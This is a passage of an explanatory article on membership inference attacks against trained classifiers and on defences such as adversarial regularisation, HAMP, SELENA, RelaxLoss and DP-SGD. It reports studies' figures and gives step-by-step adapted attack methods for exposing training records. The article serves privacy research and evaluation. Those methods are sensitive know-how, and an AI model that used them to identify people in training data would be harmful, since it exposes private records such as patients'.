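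Averaging repeated answers would reduce the noise. Suppose membership raises a logit difference by 1 and the noise on that difference has a standard deviation of 2. With one answer, the separation is 0.5 and the attacker finds 3.4% of members at a 1% FPR. Averaging 100 answers cuts the standard deviation to 0.2 and raises the separation to 5, which would expose nearly every member if the noise were the only obstacle. In practice, scores also vary between training runs, so the attack would work roughly as well as it does on an undefended model. The spread of the answers also leaks information, because it depends on R, from which the attacker can work out the original entropy.

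Storing answers would stop exact repeats, but an attacker could still send slightly altered copies of the record unless the developer also rounds queries as MemGuard does.

### The case for adversarial regularisation in 2026

The recent DynaNoise study also tests adversarial regularisation. The table shows the highest accuracy that any of the study's six attacks reached. ImageNet-10 is a set of photographs in ten classes, and the SST-2 model is DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model.

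| Data | Model accuracy, undefended | Model accuracy, defended | Best attack, undefended | Best attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.8% | 75.7% | 63.9% | 58.4% |
| ImageNet-10 | 79.6% | 73.2% | 60.0% | 54.3% |
| SST-2 | 86.4% | 70.9% | 56.7% | 51.5% |

The defence lowered accuracy by more than 15 points on SST-2, where there was little leakage to remove. Forough and Haddadi suggest that a pre-trained language model already gives similar predictions on members and non-members, so the simulated attacker has little to learn from. All the shadow models in this test were also undefended, so the test probably underestimates leakage from the defended models.

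The best argument for adversarial regularisation is that it still offers some protection against attackers who adapt to it. Song and Mittal designed their attacks with the defence in mind, and the attacks still lost eight or nine points. The defence also removes most of what label-only attacks can learn beyond the gap, adds no computation when answering queries, and can preserve much more accuracy than strong differential privacy. In *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2025), training a Purchase100 model with DP-SGD at ε = 2.38 reduced its test accuracy from 87.5% to 61.2%. A developer who can't accept such a loss might reasonably prefer a partial defence if outsiders can only query the model.

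However, ordinary regularisation offers the same protection with less loss of accuracy. Khalil and colleagues did not test adversarial regularisation, but in the same experiment L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, raised accuracy slightly, to 88.4%, and cut the attack's AUC from 57.3% to 52.2%. Jebreel and Sánchez similarly found in 2026 that measures against overfitting, or starting from a pre-trained model, removed much of LiRA's advantage without reducing accuracy.

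Nasr and colleagues compared their defence with L2 regularisation and found theirs far better. When attack accuracy was close to 50%, the L2 model had a test accuracy of only 32.1%, compared with 76.5% for theirs. But a lighter L2 penalty in the same experiment gave a test accuracy of 81.3% and an attack accuracy of 60%. Song and Mittal's adapted attack later reached a similar accuracy, 59.5%, against an adversarially regularised model with a test accuracy of 76.6%. The comparison is inexact because the two attacks differ.

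Early stopping can't always replace adversarial regularisation. When Khalil and colleagues stopped training early on CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy, the attack's AUC fell only from 60.3% to 60.2%. The model had already fitted 99.97% of its training images by then. Song and Mittal had stopped early enough to lose several points of accuracy. Adversarial regularisation might therefore be worth trying if a developer has abundant reference data and neither early stopping nor L2 regularisation reduces the gap, but it needs to protect members better than they do at equal accuracy against an adapted attacker.

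These tests of adversarial regularisation all report accuracy over many records, which can hide severe exposure of a few, and none measured the TPR at a low FPR. On CIFAR-10, Aerni and colleagues found that an attack's TPR at a 0.1% FPR was 4% over all records and 99.9% for the most exposed record. Khalil and colleagues found that the members still identifiable in models that don't overfit were often outliers in their class, such as noisy or hard images.

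The design of adversarial regularisation gives little reason to expect it to protect outliers. The penalty is an average over the training set, so one outlier among 20,000 members contributes 1/20,000 of it. The attack network also can't identify the record as an outlier, because its only inputs are a prediction and a label. A confident prediction on an outlier resembles a normal one, even when a model that hadn't trained on the record would have got it wrong.

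## How much do reported results change when the attack is adapted?

Aerni and colleagues left adversarial regularisation and MemGuard out of their 2024 study because earlier attacks had already defeated both. They tested five other defences, none of which carries a formal guarantee:

- HAMP trains a model to give less confident predictions, then scrambles the confidences it returns.
- RelaxLoss stops the training loss from falling too far. Whenever the average loss of a batch drops below a target, training takes a step that raises it.
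- SELENA trains 25 "teacher" models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a "student" model to reproduce their predictions. For each record, the student uses only teachers that did not train on it.
- Data-free distillation also has a teacher and a student, but the student trains on synthetic pictures that a generator makes with the teacher's help. It never receives a private picture.
- Self-supervised learning trains most of the network on pictures without labels and then fits a small classifier to the labels. It is not meant as a privacy defence, but it differs enough from ordinary training to mislead a standard attack.

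All tests used CIFAR-10. Where a defence had privacy settings, Aerni and colleagues tuned them for the most privacy they could get with at least 88% accuracy. They set aside 500 of the 50,000 training images as audit records and trained each model on the other 49,500 plus a random half of the 500. With 64 models per defence, the attacker makes 32,000 guesses. Half are about non-members, so a 0.1% FPR allows 16 false alarms.

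Measured leakage rose both because Aerni and colleagues adapted the attack to the defence and because they aimed it at records that were more exposed than average. A reader who compares only the first and last figures could attribute to adaptation an increase that came mostly from the choice of records.

### Better attacks on ordinary records

On models defended with HAMP, LiRA found 2.1% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate when the audit records were ordinary images. The label-only attack, which ignores the confidence scores that HAMP scrambles, found almost three times as many.

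Self-supervised learning needed a different change. LiRA measures the confidence in the correct class, which comes from the small classifier, but most of the memorising happens in the encoder, the large part of the network that turns a picture into a list of numbers. Training rewards the encoder for giving similar lists to two altered copies of the same picture. The adapted attack therefore measures that similarity:

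1. Make two randomly altered copies of the target picture and compute the cosine similarity ρ between the model's outputs for them.
2. Convert it to log((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)), which spreads out values close to 1 so that they roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Repeat this six times and average the results.
4. Use the average as the score in LiRA, with shadow models trained in the same way as the target.

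The table gives the TPR at a 0.1% FPR for SimCLR and MoCo, two versions of self-supervised learning.

| Method | LiRA | Adapted attack, predictions only | Adapted attack, with encoder access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 5.8% | 7.1% | about 17% |
| MoCo | 2.0% | 3.6% | 23.6% |

When the attacker has the same access as in LiRA, the new score helps only a little. Most of the increase comes from giving the attacker access to the encoder's output. The increase matters to a developer who publishes an encoder for others to build on, and much less to one who publishes only the classifier's answers.

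Aerni and colleagues used LiRA unchanged against RelaxLoss, SELENA and data-free distillation. They tried but failed to build a stronger attack on data-free distillation.

### One record at 99.9%, all records at 4%

To see how much exposure varies between records, they used 20,000 undefended models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10. They kept 64 as shadow models, attacked the rest with LiRA and counted the successes in two ways.

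On average, the attack found 4% of a model's members when each model had a single threshold, set so that the attack wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of that model's non-members. Success can also be measured for one picture across all the models, with a threshold set so that the attack wrongly flags the picture in at most 0.1% of the models trained without it. Measured this way, the attack detected the most exposed picture in 99.9% of the models that had trained on it.

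Both counts use the same attack scores. An average detection rate of 4% could mean that the attack finds each member 4% of the time, or that it always finds one member in 25 and never finds the others. In CIFAR-10, a small group of images was far more exposed than the rest. This group included people labelled "truck", a boat on land and an aeroplane without wings.

Measuring one record this precisely takes thousands of models. Aerni and colleagues got a similar result with 64 models by testing 500 canaries in each. The result depended heavily on which canaries they chose. Random pictures would give about 4% again. The 500 most exposed pictures together gave 63%, because exposure falls quickly after the first few. Randomly mislabelled pictures came close to the single most exposed picture.

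Random labels are also useful because a model can't learn a general rule from them and has to memorise each one. If the canaries were instead 500 pictures of boats on land, the model would learn that boats can be on land, and none of them would stand out.

### Canaries chosen for each defence

The next table shows the results when the canaries suited the defence. The last column uses the adapted attack where there was one (with encoder access for SimCLR and MoCo) and LiRA otherwise.

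| Defence | Accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR: LiRA, ordinary pictures | Canaries | TPR at 0.1% FPR: best attack, canaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | Mislabelled pictures | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | Mislabelled pictures | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | Mislabelled pictures with a duplicate | 52.7% |
| SimCLR | 88.1% | 5.8% | Pictures from ImageNet | 40.6% |
| MoCo | 88.4% | 2.0% | Pictures from ImageNet | 65.0% |
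| Data-free distillation | 91.8% | 1.3% | Mislabelled pictures | 72.2% |

An undefended model with 94.1% accuracy leaked 13.4% and 100% on the same two measures.

For RelaxLoss and data-free distillation, the attack stayed the same, so the 34-fold and 56-fold increases in TPR come entirely from the choice of records. For HAMP, both changes contributed. Switching from LiRA to the label-only attack on ordinary pictures raised the TPR less than threefold, and then moving to mislabelled pictures raised it almost fivefold. On mislabelled pictures, the label-only attack beat LiRA by more than ten points, so LiRA's TPR there must have been below 18.5%. The adapted attack added more than the canaries only for the two self-supervised methods. With encoder access, the new score raised the TPR about 12-fold for MoCo and 2.9-fold for SimCLR, and the canaries then raised it about 2.8-fold and 2.4-fold.

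Data-free distillation looked like the safest of the six methods when tested on ordinary pictures, but it was the second worst on canaries. Earlier papers had argued that it protects privacy because the synthetic pictures don't look like the private ones. The synthetic pictures carry none of the canaries' wrong labels, yet the attack detected those labels in the student model. Aerni and colleagues left the explanation to later work.

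SELENA has a proof that the teachers' combined prediction for a record reveals nothing about whether that record was in the training data, but the proof considers only one record at a time. Suppose the training data contain a picture of a cat labelled "dog" and a nearly identical picture labelled "cat". For the second picture, the student trains on predictions from teachers that did not train on that picture. Some of those teachers did train on the first picture and predict "dog", which passes the wrong label to the student.

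Mislabelled pictures alone gave a TPR of 13.8% against SELENA. Aerni and colleagues then took 250 pictures, made two copies of each and mislabelled one copy. The attack found 52.7% of the mislabelled copies. It could hardly find more, because the leak depends on the correctly labelled copy, which was in the training data only half the time. When every model trained on a second copy mislabelled in the same way, the TPR reached 99.7%.

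SELENA's developers had considered such pairs unlikely in practice. Aerni and colleagues searched CIFAR-10 and found several near-duplicates with different labels, including two similar birds, one labelled "airplane". They found no pair in which both labels were wrong, so 52.7% is the more realistic figure.

Wrong labels have little effect on self-supervised models. The models predicted the assigned wrong label for only 1.3% of the mislabelled canaries in their training data, compared with 10% for random guessing. The canaries for SimCLR and MoCo were therefore ImageNet images, each from a different class.

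### DP-SGD without a useful guarantee

Papers that propose a defence without a guarantee often compare it with DP-SGD and find that DP-SGD loses too much accuracy. None of the papers that proposed these five defences used a DP-SGD model with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Aerni and colleagues considered this unfair, because a defence without a guarantee should be compared with a version of DP-SGD that also gives up its guarantee and uses only a little noise.

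They trained three such versions with a clipping norm of 1. To raise accuracy, they averaged each record's gradient over eight altered copies of the image before clipping and released a running average of the model's weights. The attacker saw only the final model. The last column gives the result for whichever of three kinds of canary leaked most.

| Noise multiplier σ | Batch size | Formal ε | Accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR, ordinary pictures | TPR at 0.1% FPR, canaries |
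|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,048 | about 3,600 | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 0.00625 | 64 | about 180 million | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| 0.003125 | 64 | about 1.1 billion | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

An ε above 100 million gives no meaningful privacy guarantee, but the DP-SGD model with 91.1% accuracy leaked 9.5% on canaries. SELENA and data-free distillation, which had similar accuracy, leaked at least 5.5 times as much. Among the models with about 88% accuracy, HAMP leaked the least after DP-SGD, but still about ten times as much.

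The advantage disappears near 92% accuracy. Halving the noise and training for 25 epochs instead of 16 increased accuracy by less than one point and the TPR from 9.5% to 63.2%. SELENA was more accurate than that model and leaked less. Aerni and colleagues suspect, without a formal proof, that no defence can protect the most exposed records at such high accuracy without public data, because a model may have to memorise rare pictures to classify similar ones correctly.

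The DP-SGD figures may also be too low. Aerni and colleagues attacked the models with ordinary LiRA because they knew of no adapted attack that did better with final-model access. Later that year, Annamalai and De Cristofaro got much higher estimates for DP-SGD by choosing the starting parameters, but Aerni and colleagues did not use that method on their models. The gap between DP-SGD and the other defences is wide enough that a somewhat better attack would probably not change the ranking.

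DP-SGD with so little noise would not protect members from an attacker who can see individual training steps. With σ = 0.00625, one step can separate members from non-members by 1/σ = 160 standard deviations of the noise. Even at σ = 0.2 the separation is 5 standard deviations, enough to find 97% of members at a 0.1% FPR if their gradients are at least as long as the clipping norm. It is therefore unsuitable for federated learning with a server that inspects the updates.

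### LiRA against models that overfit less

In March 2026 Jebreel and Sánchez tested whether LiRA's success depends on poorly trained targets. They trained CIFAR-10 models in three ways. The first followed the original LiRA experiments. The second added stronger regularisation, including dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and more varied changes to the pictures. The third applied similar regularisation while fine-tuning a model already trained on ImageNet.

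The attacker had 256 shadow models. In the last two columns, the attacker used only those models to set the threshold, aiming for an FPR of 0.001%, and 10% of candidates were members.

| Training | Accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Precision, a variance for each record | Precision, one pooled variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 93.6% | 10.3% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| More regularisation | 94.1% | 2.7% | 90.9% | 96.7% |
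| Regularisation and pre-training | 97.0% | 0.5% | 70.8% | 83.5% |

With this training, accuracy rose as leakage fell. A developer could not have seen the difference between the first two models from accuracy alone. Under the original recipe, the average loss on new pictures was 71 times the loss on training pictures, compared with 1.9 times after stronger regularisation. Across 41 configurations, models with a higher loss ratio leaked more. A developer can compute this ratio without running any attack.

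The precision figures partly reflect a badly adapted attack. When members and non-members score alike, the variances for individual records become unreliable, and a threshold from the shadow models no longer gives the intended FPR. For the regularised models, the FPR averaged 0.033% instead of 0.001%. With one pooled variance, the FPR was 0.002% and precision was 96.7%, but the attack found only 0.64% of members, about 160 of the 25,000 training pictures. Against the fine-tuned models, the same attack found about 20 members, and about one in six of the pictures it labelled as members were not.

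Jebreel and Sánchez also repeated the experiment 12 times with different random seeds, training 256 new models each time. At the strict threshold, the attack flagged 4,833 pictures in at least one repetition but only 367 in all 12. The rankings agreed fairly well across repetitions, with an average rank correlation of 0.83. They conclude that LiRA is better at ranking records by exposure than at picking out a short, fixed list.

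Their data also contain evidence of highly exposed records. For each of about 400 pictures, there was at least one repetition in which the attack recognised the picture in half or more of the 128 models trained on it, with no false alarms on the 128 models that were not. No picture reached that level in all 12 repetitions. Exposure therefore depends on chance in training as well as on the record, but Jebreel and Sánchez note that this doesn't make any particular released model safe. A hospital's published model could still expose a patient whom another training run would not have exposed.

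Deleting the exposed records is not a reliable remedy either. According to *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026), removing them often exposes others that had seemed safe, because a record stands out only relative to the rest of the data.

### Is the practical threat weak?

Jebreel and colleagues go further in their critical review and list conditions that must hold for an attack to be a real threat. The target model must not overfit, and its accuracy must be close to the best available. The attack must be precise at a realistic base rate and computationally feasible. Membership in the training data must also reveal something sensitive.

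They checked 61 combinations of attack and dataset from 13 influential papers:

- Of the 37 combinations with enough information to judge overfitting, 27 had a gap of more than ten points between training and test accuracy.
- Of the 50 with a known test accuracy, 38 fell more than 5% short of the best published result.
- Only 16 of the 61 reached 95% precision with a base rate of 10%.
- No attack met all the conditions at once.

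Under the accuracy rule, a CIFAR-10 model needs about 94.5% accuracy to count as realistic, and every defended model in Aerni and colleagues' study falls short. It is therefore fair to criticise using their figures to predict leakage from a commercial product. The shortfall matters less for a developer who has no suitable public data for pre-training, which is the situation they set out to study.

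The review gives stronger evidence that researchers have tested the wrong models than that realistic models are safe. Its condition on computation also already looks dated. It classes any attack that needs two or more extra models as computationally demanding, which excludes LiRA, but Rita and colleagues train no extra models, and Knolle and colleagues attacked public radiograph models using an extra model that already existed.

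Knolle and colleagues, whose attacks on some patients were nearly perfect, take the threat more seriously and want developers to assess the risk for each patient before releasing a model (TUM press release, 2026). *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) suggests that even this may not be enough, because including a patient's old records in training also shifted the model's predictions on that patient's later, unseen records. An attacker who holds only a later record might therefore still learn something about whether the patient was in the training data, although the paper's focus is misdiagnosis.

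These results are compatible because they measure different things. Jebreel and Sánchez measure how many members an outsider could reliably identify, which is very few for a well-trained model. Aerni and colleagues measure how reliably an attacker could recognise the most exposed member, and for the defences they tested this was often very reliably. The same attack on data-free distillation scored 1.3% on the first measure and 72.2% on the second. Jebreel and Sánchez did not insert canaries, so their 0.5% for fine-tuned models doesn't measure how well those models protect a mislabelled or unusual image.

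### Errors in the estimates themselves

Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, identify two reasons why standard evaluations overstate leakage.

One concerns the shadow models. Evaluators usually draw all the training sets from one fixed pool, so the sets overlap and the models resemble each other more than they would with fresh data. If each set contains N of the pool's N₊ records, the variance that comes from the choice of data shrinks by a factor of about

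1 − N / N₊.

Evaluators commonly use half the pool for each training set, which halves that part of the variance. Suppose a record's average scores as a member and a non-member differ by 1, and both standard deviations are truly 1. The AUC is then 0.76, but the estimate becomes 0.84 if the variances appear half as large. Jälkö and colleagues confirmed the effect on census records and pictures of tissue samples, where the estimated AUC rose steadily as the training sets took up more of the pool.

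Dividing the variance by the factor corrects the estimate but can overcorrect, because some of the variation comes from random starting parameters rather than the data. The evaluator can separate the two sources by training models at two or more values of N/N₊ and measuring how much of the variance changes with this ratio.

The other problem arises when evaluators pool the scores of many records and apply one threshold. The overall FPR is then only an average. An FPR of 0.1% over ten records could mean that nine never cause a false alarm and the tenth does so 1% of the time. Jälkö and colleagues rescale each score before pooling:

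z = ±(φ − μ_out) / s_out,

with a minus sign if the record's average score is lower for members than for non-members. Every record's non-member scores then have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the same threshold gives each record the same FPR. They compared both methods with a reference value from 4,096 models. Ordinary pooling overstated the average TPR, while the rescaled scores came close to the reference with as few as 64 models.

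Both problems could affect Aerni and colleagues' figures, because their models share 49,500 training images and they pool the scores of all canaries. They compared the shared-data models with models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10 and found that sharing made little difference. But those halves also come from a fixed pool, so the comparison could not have detected a bias that affects both designs.

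The small variance is correct for an attacker who already knows the other 49,500 records, as differential privacy assumes, but too small for an outsider who must collect similar data. All the defences went through the same procedure, so a gap such as that between 72.2% and 9.5% is probably real, while the difference between 72.2% and 74.1% means little.

### What a report on a defence needs to state

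Published figures are hard to compare even without a defence. At a 0.1% FPR on undefended CIFAR-10 models, LiRA found 8.4% of members in Carlini and colleagues' experiments, 10.3% in Jebreel and Sánchez's, and both 4% and 13.4% in Aerni and colleagues', who used two different training set-ups. A defence that leaks 5% might therefore have removed most of the leakage or none of it. To make a result comparable, a report needs to state:

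- The accuracy of the defended model, and both the accuracy and the leakage of an undefended model trained on the same data.
- What the attacker sees, how many shadow models the attacker has, whether those models include the defence, and how much training data they share with the target.
- Which records the attack targeted. If they were canaries, the report should explain why that kind is likely to be exposed under this defence, and should also give the result for ordinary records.
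- Where the threshold came from, whether one threshold served all records, and how many non-member trials lie behind the FPR. With only 16 false alarms, a measured FPR of 0.1% could easily be 0.05% or 0.15%.
- How many versions of the attack the evaluators tried. Rita and colleagues, for example, report the best of 36 settings for their synthetic neighbours, which shows what the method can achieve but overstates what an attacker would get without knowing the best setting.
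- The leakage of a DP-SGD model with the same accuracy, together with its noise multiplier, clipping norm, batch size and number of epochs.
- How much the result varies between training runs.

The HAMP model had 88.0% accuracy, compared with 94.1% for an undefended one. The attacker had 63 shadow models trained under the same defence and saw only the predicted classes for 18 altered copies of each picture. With one threshold for all 500 mislabelled canaries, the attack found 28.5% of them at a 0.1% FPR. It found about 6% of ordinary members. For a DP-SGD model with 88.3% accuracy, the detection rate on the worst canaries was 2.7%.
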